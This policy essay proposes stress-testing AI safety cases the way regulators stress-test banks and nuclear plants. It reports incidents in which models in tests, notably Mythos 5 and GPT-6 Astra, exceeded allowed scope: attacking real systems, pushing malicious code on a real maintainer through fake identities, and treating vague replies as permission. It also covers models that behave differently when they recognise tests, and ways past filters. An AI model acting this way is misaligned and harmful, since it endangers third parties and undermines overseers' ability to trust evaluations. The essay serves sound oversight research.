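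Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, later explained in a speech why the test succeeded (Federal Reserve, 2025). The scenario included a further severe fall in house prices, which investors feared most. Regulators estimated each bank's losses under this scenario, calculated how much capital each one needed and published the figures. Because some banks fell short, investors had more reason to believe the good results of the others.

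The Treasury had also promised to supply the missing capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) consider this promise critical in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. Without it, announcing that a bank was short of capital could have caused the run that people feared. A regulator without such funding has a reason to choose a scenario that every bank will pass.

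The Federal Reserve then made the tests annual, and Congress wrote stress testing into law in 2010. According to figures from the Senate Banking Committee, the capital of the 34 large banking groups in the 2017 test had risen from 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5%. Capital rules also became stricter in those years, so the tests were not the only cause of the increase.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

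An earlier American stress test had failed badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress set up to buy and guarantee home loans. In 1992 Congress gave them a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO spent almost ten years building the models. When the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

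Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters the rule applied, the last ending in June 2008. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They found the model was out of date. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, although lenders had since loosened their standards. The model also left out credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model had predicted.

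The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% in the scenario and by 18% in reality. Worse, prices in the scenario rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. The test covered only loans that the companies already held or guaranteed, and the loans that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008.

If OFHEO had kept updating the model and added the missing variables, the test would have shown a capital shortage about a year before mid-2008. With the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, it would have shown one at the end of 2006, but nobody knew then how far prices would fall. The first result is more damning because OFHEO could have re-estimated the model from newer loans at any time. Frame and colleagues also point out that a scenario milder than the eventual crisis does not prove that a test was badly designed. A regulator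 could always choose a scenario extreme enough that no company would ever fail, but the cost might exceed the benefit.

OFHEO had a warning that its elaborate test was too lenient. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's capital requirement under the test was always below 2%, while a simple legal minimum required between 3% and 4.5%. Even the legal minimum was too low to save the company.

### Whether banks should see the models

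The law required OFHEO to publish its entire model, including its parameters, so any important change required a cumbersome public procedure. Frame and colleagues suggest this may be one reason OFHEO never updated the model. The same worry has divided the Federal Reserve, which until recently kept much of its own models secret.

Banks object that a secret calculation can force them to hold billions of dollars more capital, and that they cannot check it for mistakes. Their trade groups sued in 2024. They complained that opaque models produced volatile requirements (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, largely agrees. She told the board that the programme had long suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

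The main argument for keeping stress-test models secret is that banks could use the details to look safer than they are. Suppose a published model assumes that hotel loans lose 5% in a recession, while a bank expects 10% based on its own records. The test would then count only half the losses the bank expects on those loans. If many banks notice this gap, they may all make more hotel loans, and the model's error would then endanger the whole banking system.

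Barr makes this argument in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He also expects banks to buy temporary protection that reduces their losses in the test but which they could not keep in a real crisis. He thinks that when the Federal Reserve invites comments, banks will object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements but not to those that are too generous. If this happened every year, it would push requirements down.

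In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comments each year, with Barr alone voting against. It would publish the equations, variables and coefficients, along with each model's limitations and the alternatives that staff had considered (Federal Reserve, 2025). The board also proposed changing the models. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the previous two tests by about one percentage point, worth roughly $115 billion. According to the proposal, changes to the income model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely partly on the banks' own estimates.

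In February 2026 the board froze existing buffers until 2027 so that it could correct the models before using them to set new buffers. The 2026 results therefore did not change any bank's buffer. Barr dissented again, objecting in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that the freeze kept buffers at outdated levels when newer data were available.

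The board adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The public can now comment each year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two tests. It estimates that the changes will roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. But averaging means that if a bank takes on much more risk in one year, its next buffer will reflect only half of the increase.

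Both sides have a point, and the evidence does not settle how much gaming the reforms will cause. Barr notes that the Federal Reserve accepted in its 2025 proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. Public comments could help supervisors find an outdated model, or could make them reluctant to change one. The Federal Reserve proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025 but tested the banks' balance sheets as they stood at the end of December, which gave banks two months to adjust. Publishing scenarios only after the date of the data would remove that opportunity, but it would not stop a bank from gradually shifting towards loans whose risks the models underestimate.

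### The danger that the scenarios left out

For years the Federal Reserve's main scenario was a deep recession in which interest rates fell. Falling rates raise the value of bonds a bank already owns. In 2022 rates rose sharply instead, which hurt Silicon Valley Bank.

Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's test. Its parent group was large enough by 2021, but transition periods and a two-year cycle for groups of its size meant that its first test was not due until 2024. An earlier test would probably not have exposed the danger. Long-term rates fell in the 2022 and 2023 scenarios, so the bank's bonds would have gained value. The test also measures whether losses would use up a bank's capital over nine quarters, whereas the run on Silicon Valley Bank took two days.

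The bank ran its own liquidity stress tests and repeatedly failed them from July 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the collapse, managers responded partly by switching to less conservative assumptions. A failed test helps only if somebody has to act on the result and cannot change the test instead.

A single scenario can move interest rates in only one direction at a time. OFHEO's test, despite its faults, included one scenario in which rates rose sharply and another in which they fell sharply. Under the September reforms, the Federal Reserve will test banks with large trading operations against two market shocks a year and count whichever causes the larger loss. Silicon Valley Bank did not have large trading operations, so this change would not have applied to it. Even in the 2026 test, changes in the market value of available-for-sale bonds affected projected capital only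 for the largest and most international banks and for others that had chosen to count those changes.

### Starting from the failure

Supervisors and banks also use two simpler or more open-ended methods. The table compares them with a scenario test, using the invented bank with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100. Its bonds lose 1.5 in value for each percentage point that interest rates rise.

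| Method | How it works | Invented bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Change one factor and hold the rest fixed. | Rates rise by 2 points, and the bank loses 3. | In a crisis, several things usually go wrong together. |
| Scenario test | Change several factors together in a consistent story. | A recession costs the bank 4. | It reveals little about dangers outside the story. |
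| Reverse stress test | Start from failure and work out which events would bring it about. | The ratio reaches 4.5% after a loss of 5.5. Rates could rise by about 3.7 points, or by 2 points while loans lose 2.5. | Analysts may overlook a route to failure or dismiss it as implausible. |

A reverse stress test starts from a bank's failure and works back to what could cause it, so nobody has to guess in advance which scenario matters. It does not show how likely the failure is. At Silicon Valley Bank, analysts could have started from the day the bank could not pay its depositors and worked back to a forced sale of bonds at a loss. By 2022 the bank's own records showed both the losses on its bonds and its large uninsured deposits. Analysts would have needed to connect only those two facts, though the connection is easier to see in hindsight.

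Stress tests can also have a qualitative part, in which supervisors judge how well a bank understands its own risks. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to pay more to its shareholders, although the bank's projected capital stayed above the minimum. Supervisors had found weaknesses in how Citigroup estimated its revenue and losses under stress. Banks complained that such objections were unpredictable, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve stopped raising them against most banks.

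Without the qualitative part, a bank has less reason to look for risks that the official models miss. Barr fears that publishing the models will make this worse, because banks may invest less in their own analysis and adjust their business to suit the Federal Reserve's models. If they do, they and their supervisor will tend to overlook the same risks.

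## A stress test for a safety case

A regulator could stress-test a safety case much as financial regulators stress-test banks. It would assume that a specified adverse event, such as theft of the model, has happened and work out whether the safety case still meets its acceptance criterion. Officials in an ordinary review check whether a safeguard works, but in a stress test they would assume it has failed and examine what protection remains.

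People in AI often use "stress test" more loosely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, uses "stress-testing" to describe its staff's attempts to get past developers' monitoring systems. That is red-teaming, in which skilled people attack a safeguard to see whether it works. A stress test starts from the assumption that the safeguard has failed. It is therefore useful even when a red team finds nothing, because the team may have missed something.

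A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route of attack, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result would still count against a safety case that relies on the model being unable to do such things, but it does not show how many real attacks would succeed if customers used the model with its safeguards on.

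In an incident drill, staff practise responding to a simulated emergency. The drill shows how long they take, and a stress test can use that time to estimate how much harm could happen before they finish.

### Designing the test

The regulator first chooses the events. The table applies five of them to Alder, the invented developer. Alder claims that its model cannot carry out a complete attack by itself (claim 1), that with safeguards on, it does not significantly help unskilled attackers (claim 2) or skilled ones (claim 4), that it does not attack systems on its own initiative (claim 3), and that nobody will steal it (claim 5).

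| Assumed event | Claims that fail | What still protects the public |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable way past the filter spreads online. | 2 and 4, unless monitoring is enough by itself | Monitoring and the model's limited ability |
| Thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. | 5, and also 2 and 4 for anyone who has the copy | The model's limited ability, until the thieves improve it |
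| A new tool lets the model complete whole attacks. | 1, and the tests behind 2 and 4 are out of date | The filter, monitoring and the model's good behaviour |
| A test environment proves to be connected to the internet. | None, because the safety case covers only customers' use | Mostly the model's good behaviour, if the testers have switched off its safeguards |
| One fault disables both the filter and the monitoring. | 2 and 4 | The model's limited ability |

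Most of these events have precedents. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that could get past the defences of the best-protected AI systems. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model after a chain of breaches at other companies, though not necessarily to its weights. Zero Energy showed how quickly abilities can jump from one model to the next. AISI has also found that agents do better when testers let them use more computing power, so abilities can rise without a new model.

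Connected test environments are the best documented of the five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. One case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search missed a set of records.

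The regulator then traces each event through the argument. It marks as false every assumption that the event breaks, then every claim that depends on one of those assumptions, and so on up to the conclusion. This can reveal dangers that the safety case doesn't cover, as well as claims that fail. For example, a connected test environment would endanger the public without contradicting anything in Alder's safety case, so Alder needs to extend the case to cover its own tests.

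The next steps are to estimate the remaining risk and then act on the result. The regulator should set the assumptions behind the estimate, and the consequence that will follow from it, before anyone knows the result. Otherwise a developer with a release date to meet might make the assumptions less severe, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it failed its own stress tests.

### A worked example

Suppose that Alder has improved its filter since the review and that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse its model. The filter misses 1% of them, monitoring misses 10% of those, and 10% of the remainder succeed. All these figures are invented. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

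1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1

or one every ten years on average. The regulator can now change the figures that the assumed event affects and leave the others alone.

| Condition | Filter misses | Monitoring misses | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Filter fails | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Filter and monitoring fail | 50% | 50% | 25 |

Suppose the regulator has replaced Alder's "very unlikely" with a limit of 0.2 successful attacks a year, where a successful attack shuts down a hospital's computers for a day. This limit would be far too lenient for attacks that kill thousands of people. Alder meets the limit in normal conditions, but if the filter fails for a whole year, the expected number of successful attacks is 25 times the limit.

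But Alder could repair the filter or suspend access to the model much sooner. If it takes d days, the expected number for the year is

0.1 + (5 − 0.1) × d / 365

which stays below 0.2 if d is no more than about seven days. If the monitoring fails too, Alder has only about a day and a half. The regulator could therefore approve the release on condition that Alder shows, in an unannounced drill, that it can cut off access within those times. If Alder is too slow, it has to add another protection or sell to fewer customers.

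Alder's time to respond starts when the safeguard fails, which may be well before anybody notices. Attackers may also rush to use a new way past the filter before Alder closes it. If attempts quadrupled, Alder would have less than two days to deal with a failed filter, even if its monitoring was working normally.

Theft is different because Alder cannot switch off a stolen copy. Suppose thieves take the model at the start of the year and make 20 attempts with it. Two succeed because the stolen copy has no filter or monitoring. To stay within the limit, Alder would have to show that the yearly chance of such a theft is below 5%. If the thieves published the model and all 1,000 attempts used the published copy, 100 would succeed, and the chance of theft would have to be below about 0.1%. If nobody could support such a figure, Alder would have to show that the model is much less useful to attackers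 than the example assumes, or keep the model unreleased.

### When protections fail together

The normal estimate of 0.1 looks reassuring mainly because an attacker has to get past two protections. How much the second one adds depends on whether both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing, as in the table, unnoticed for a whole year. If the failures are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is about 0.41. If a single fault causes both, it is about 1.35, more than three times as high, even though each protection is just as reliable. Nearly all of that total comes from the 5% chance that both fail together.

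Alder's filter and monitoring might both rely on the same AI model to recognise dangerous requests. Alder would overlook this if it had tested the monitoring on ordinary harmful requests. The 10% in the calculation has to be measured on requests that got past the filter, which are likely to be the hardest to spot.

Other shared causes lie outside the safeguards. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Another possible shared cause is a jump in model ability. AISI warns that isolation and monitoring could both become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

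A regulator could ask Alder to list everything each safeguard depends on, including software, suppliers, staff and administrator accounts. Anything that appears under two safeguards should get its own scenario. This doesn't require estimating probabilities, and it may be the most useful part of the exercise.

### Working back from a failure

A reverse stress test of the same safety case assumes the limit has been broken and identifies the smallest changes that could have caused it. Alder's normal estimate is half the limit, so doubling any one of the four figures would be enough. The filter could miss 2% of attempts instead of 1%, the monitoring could miss 20%, attackers could succeed 20% of the time, or there could be 2,000 attempts. If all four figures rose by the same proportion, an increase of about 19% in each would be enough.

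The first test assumed that half of all attempts got past the filter. The reverse test shows that a miss rate of 2% would be enough to use up the whole margin, and Alder's testers would struggle to distinguish that from 1%. In Alder's original test, three of 150 disguised requests got through, or 2%, but a filter with a true miss rate of 1% would let three or more through about one time in five. Alder would need a much larger test before relying on the 1% figure.

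Analysts can also imagine that Alder's model has just helped somebody shut down a hospital, and list every way it could have happened: a criminal got past both safeguards, a thief used a stolen copy, an employee used a version without the filter, or the model did it during a test. They can then look for anything that several of these routes share. If one administrator account can switch off the filter, silence alerts and copy the weights, protecting that account does more good than slightly improving the filter.

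### AISI's tests with the safeguards off

AISI has already run tests that resemble parts of such a stress test. In July 2026 it compared two simulated networks in 122 runs, with seven models trying to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access to measure what they could do at their best.

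In ten runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a real person to accept it, but the person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases people's vigilance prevented it, rather than a technical barrier.

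AISI had not planned a stress test, but it had turned off the filters, given the runs open internet access, and was not monitoring them for this kind of behaviour. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected them on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A developer that needed three days to notice a failure could meet Alder's seven-day limit but not the limit of a day and a half.

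The proportion of runs is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. This error does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI had named several systems as out of bounds, according to OpenAI, but had not explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

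For its September test of GPT-6 Astra, AISI used other language models to simulate the whole environment, so that nothing could reach a real person. AISI again turned the cyber filters off to see what the model would attempt, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

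A regulator could apply these figures to the scenario of a connected test environment. Suppose a developer ran 20 tests before noticing the connection, that the tests were independent and that the models behaved as they did in AISI's simulation. At an attack rate of 29.2%, at least one attack would be almost certain. At 6.3%, the chance would still be about 73%. The models' good behaviour alone would therefore be far too weak a protection in that scenario. The remaining step of a stress test, which AISI did not take, is to estimate how many attacks would cause harm and compare the result with a limit.

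### Models that recognise tests

AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas simulating a recession does not make a bank's borrowers more likely to repay their loans. Models often do recognise tests. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the operators was, despite countermeasures.

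*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures this evaluation awareness. It mixes records of tests with records of real use and measures how reliably a model can tell them apart. It also measures how easy each test is to recognise, which a regulator could use to reject tests that most models identify as tests.

Recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour in different ways. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends that testers report what kind of test a model thinks it is taking, because different beliefs affect its behaviour differently. If a developer reports only how often its model mentions being tested, the regulator lacks much of the information it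 needs.

AISI's July incident was nearly the reverse of the usual fear, which is that a model behaves well in tests and badly in real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the summary the model worked from to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

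Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised the test.

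More realistic tests help, but they can also be more dangerous. The July runs reached real people because AISI wanted realistic conditions, and the September simulations were safe partly because they were artificial. AISI says the main limitation of the September results is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

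A stress test partly avoids the problem, because the regulator does not have to find out whether the model's good behaviour is genuine. The regulator can assume that the model behaves well only in tests, strike out claim 3, and check whether Alder's safeguards would still contain the model. Alder's existing figures would not be enough for this check, because they come from human testers trying to misuse the model, and the model itself might find different ways past the safeguards.

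### How far the comparison with banks holds

To run a stress test, bank supervisors need a model that estimates the losses an event would cause. They have decades of data on loans, yet the model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac underestimated defaults by a factor of four or five. Alder's equivalent multiplies four numbers, two of which nobody knows well. If the true number of attempts is between 300 and 3,000, and between 3% and 30% of the remaining attacks succeed, the normal estimate could be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.9.

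The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the estimated total. A failed filter multiplies the expected number of attacks by 50 whatever the number of attempts, as long as the event does not change the number of attempts. That factor depends only on how often the filter misses, which testers can measure much better than the number of criminals. A regulator could therefore use the test to find out which failures matter most and how quickly a developer must respond, while treating the total as a rough guess.

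Banks also measure every loss in money, so supervisors can add losses on bad loans to losses from falling bond prices. Regulators have no common unit for adding expected attacks on hospitals to the chance that a model escapes its developer's control. Alder would need a separate test with its own limit for each kind of harm. To combine the results into one figure, a regulator would have to decide how much of one harm equals a given amount of another.

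Supervisors can base severe scenarios on past crises, but AI has had only incidents. AISI designed its September simulations around earlier incidents and considers such information valuable for assessing models. But it also describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent and unsolved problem. A regulator that tested only for a repeat of what happened in July 2026 would make the same mistake as those who planned for falling interest rates before rates rose.

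The last requirement is a way to deal with bad results. Judge, in Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, agrees with Frame and colleagues that the Treasury's money for weak banks was critical to the 2009 test. An AI regulator would have no equivalent if a test showed that a model used by thousands of businesses was unsafe and the only remedy was to switch it off overnight. The regulator would be more willing to choose a severe scenario if it could limit the model to certain customers or tasks, and if important services had a substitute ready.

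Judge also points out that banks' own stress tests show supervisors how well a bank manages its risks. Such tests may transfer to AI better than the official test does, because Alder knows its systems better than any regulator. An official could ask Alder to design its own worst scenario, and would learn a lot about how it manages risk if it chose one it could easily survive.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* suggests that bank stress tests, like cybersecurity tests, may serve more to produce useful information about risk than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft sells AI products and would benefit from light enforcement. Its description also fits American banks only partly, since a formula normally turns their results into a capital requirement. Still, it makes sense for an AI regulator to begin by using the results to ask better questions, and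 to attach automatic consequences only to the parts it can measure, such as the time a developer takes to cut off access.

### Keeping the tests secret

A developer that knows exactly which requests or simulated networks a regulator will use could train its model to do well on them without making it safer. Something similar happened before the 2008 crisis, when credit rating agencies helped design some of the securities they later rated, which were then sure to get good ratings. Bank supervisors change their scenarios every year partly to keep banks from preparing for a known test.

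An AI regulator has more reason than a bank supervisor to change its tests, because the model may recognise an old one even if the developer has not tried to cheat. But complete secrecy would prevent developers from pointing out mistakes, as American banks complained. The regulator could publish the types of scenario, the limits and the consequences, so that Alder would know it had to survive the loss of its filter. It would keep the particular requests, network and date secret until it had stopped using them, then publish them, except for details that would help attackers.

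### One scenario for every developer

If Alder and its competitors each choose their own scenarios, a regulator cannot tell whether the company with the best result is the safest or just chose the easiest scenario. Testing all developers on the same scenario, with the same assumptions about attackers, would make their results comparable. It would also reveal dangers that no company can see from its own safety case.

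Suppose four developers each face Alder's 1,000 attempts a year and have the same safeguards, and somebody discovers a disguise that gets past them half the time. Three of the developers suspend access within a day, and the fourth takes 30 days. If the fourth faced only its usual number of attempts, it would expect about 0.4 successful attacks in that time. But if all the attackers who can no longer use the other three move to the fourth, it would face four times as many attempts and expect about 1.6 successful attacks. Its own stress test would have underestimated the danger because it left out what competitors would do.

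A joint test would also show which suppliers several developers share, such as a cloud provider or a company that builds test environments. The regulator would need confidential information from each developer to find these connections, and it could warn all of them without revealing which were exposed. It could then repeat the scenario with the shared supplier unavailable.

Some attackers would move to models outside the regulator's reach. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of frontier models released four to seven months earlier. No developer can suspend access to a model that people have already downloaded. A joint test should therefore include at least one scenario in which every regulated developer responds perfectly but the attackers use an open-weight model.

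## Measurements that could stand in for capital and liquidity ratios

A regulator could stress-test an AI developer only occasionally. Between tests, it would need figures it could check every month or quarter, much as a bank supervisor checks a bank's capital ratio (its loss-absorbing funds divided by its risk-weighted assets).

Four properties make the capital ratio useful. Capital, loans and losses are all amounts of money, so supervisors can compare one bank with another. Auditors check the figures behind the ratio. It is clearly connected to safety, because capital absorbs a bank's losses. The rules also set levels in advance at which the supervisor must act or the bank must cut its dividends, so nobody has to be persuaded first that action is needed. A measurement that served the same purpose for AI developers would need all four properties.

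Even the capital ratio has a weakness in its risk weights. A bank with capital of 10 and 100 of business loans, which the rules count in full, has a ratio of 10%. If it replaces half the loans with equally risky assets that the rules count at only 20% of their value, its risk-weighted assets fall to 60 and its ratio rises to about 17%, although it can absorb no more losses than before and is just as likely to suffer them.

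### Colours for nuclear reactors

Nuclear safety has no equivalent of a balance sheet, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built a substitute. Since April 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has combined indicators that operators report with inspectors' findings. The NRC rates each indicator and finding green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst. Operators submit their data every quarter, and inspectors regularly check it. The table gives the levels for five of the indicators, from the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*.

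| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | More than 3 | More than 6 | More than 25 |
| Emergency power index (roughly, the added yearly chance of damage to the reactor core) | Above 1 in 1 million | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Leakage of reactor coolant, as a share of the permitted limit | Above 50% | Above 100% | – |
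| Emergency tasks, mostly in drills, that staff did correctly and on time | Below 90% | Below 70% | – |
| Safety system failures in a year (pressurised water reactors) | More than 5 | – | – |

The change in the yearly chance of core damage is the closest thing the nuclear industry has to a common unit. Inspectors also use it to rate their findings. As AI Analytics explains, they estimate how much each fault adds to the chance of core damage or a large early release of radiation, and that estimate determines the finding's colour rating. This lets them compare a broken pump with a faulty procedure, though the estimate is only as good as the plant model it relies on.

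Some indicators have no yellow or red level because the NRC could not tie them directly to data on risk. The white levels are even less closely tied to risk. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set them where 95% of reactors had historically done better. A white indicator therefore means that a plant is unusual, whereas yellow and red mostly mean that it is less safe. An AI regulator could set levels like the white ones without a model of risk. But it would have only a handful of developers to compare, and if all of them did badly on a measure, bad results would count as normal.

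The NRC also sets the consequences in advance. Each quarter it uses the colours to place every reactor in one of five columns of an "Action Matrix", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. A white indicator may bring more oversight, and a yellow one requires the NRC to take specific action.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a thin lining remained, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. If it had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

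Congress's audit office, the GAO, investigated why the regulator had noticed nothing. *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) found that the plant had received only green ratings from the start of the colour system until the discovery.

One of the measured quantities was coolant leakage, which the NRC limited to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. Until mid-1998 Davis-Besse had lost about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. After a repair in 1999 it lost between 0.15 and 0.25, as much as four times the old rate but still at most a quarter of the limit. The crack that caused the hole probably leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. The limit dated from 1973 and reflected what technology could detect then, so a plant could stay well within it while its reactor lid dissolved. The NRC's present leakage indicator would probably miss such a leak too, because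 it counts only leakage from sources the operator has identified.

Other warning signs had no indicator. The plant's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned acid out of them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember them and said he would not have thought them important. There was also no direct indicator of safety culture at the plant, where managers had been putting production first.

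The good grades made it less likely that anyone would find the hole. The NRC inspected plants it considered good performers less often and discussed them less at its meetings. Under the new system, inspectors also left minor issues out of their reports.

In late 2001, NRC officials considered ordering the plant to shut down early and look for cracks. They estimated that the risk was above the level the agency generally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low. The NRC still let the plant run until February 2002. It had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, and it believed it needed firm proof of a leak, which nobody could get without shutting the plant down.

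GAO recommended that the NRC find ways to spot declining safety earlier. The NRC objected that this would draw it into managing the plants. An AI regulator could avoid much of that problem by comparing every figure with the company's past figures as well as with a limit. At Davis-Besse, that would have meant asking why leakage had quadrupled and why a rare cleaning job had become routine.

### Distance from a capability threshold

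The most obvious candidate for AI is the distance between a model's abilities and the capability threshold at which its developer must have stronger protection. Measuring that distance requires a scale of ability. The best-known scale is the time horizon from METR, the research organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

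In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimates the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 24-hour threshold could not have told from this estimate whether the model had passed it.

The interval is wide because the best models now complete most of the tasks, leaving few that are hard enough to distinguish between them. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or longer, and it had to estimate the human time for many of the long tasks. With so little data on long tasks, small decisions by the analyst change the result. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

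METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those tasks should help at the top of the scale, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

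An hour of task length is also a poor common unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer.

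Another objection is that the horizon overstates what models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that models can only complete much shorter tasks in real research. METR's November results partly support him. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. How much this matters depends on which ability the threshold covers. Tidy tasks may be a poor guide to research ability but a fair guide to cyberattacks, because a break-in either works or fails.

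Thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a different measure of the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text during its first stage of training, so lower is better. It needs no human testers and does not run out of hard tasks. But it depends on the texts used, leaves out everything that later training adds, and has no known connection to a particular danger.

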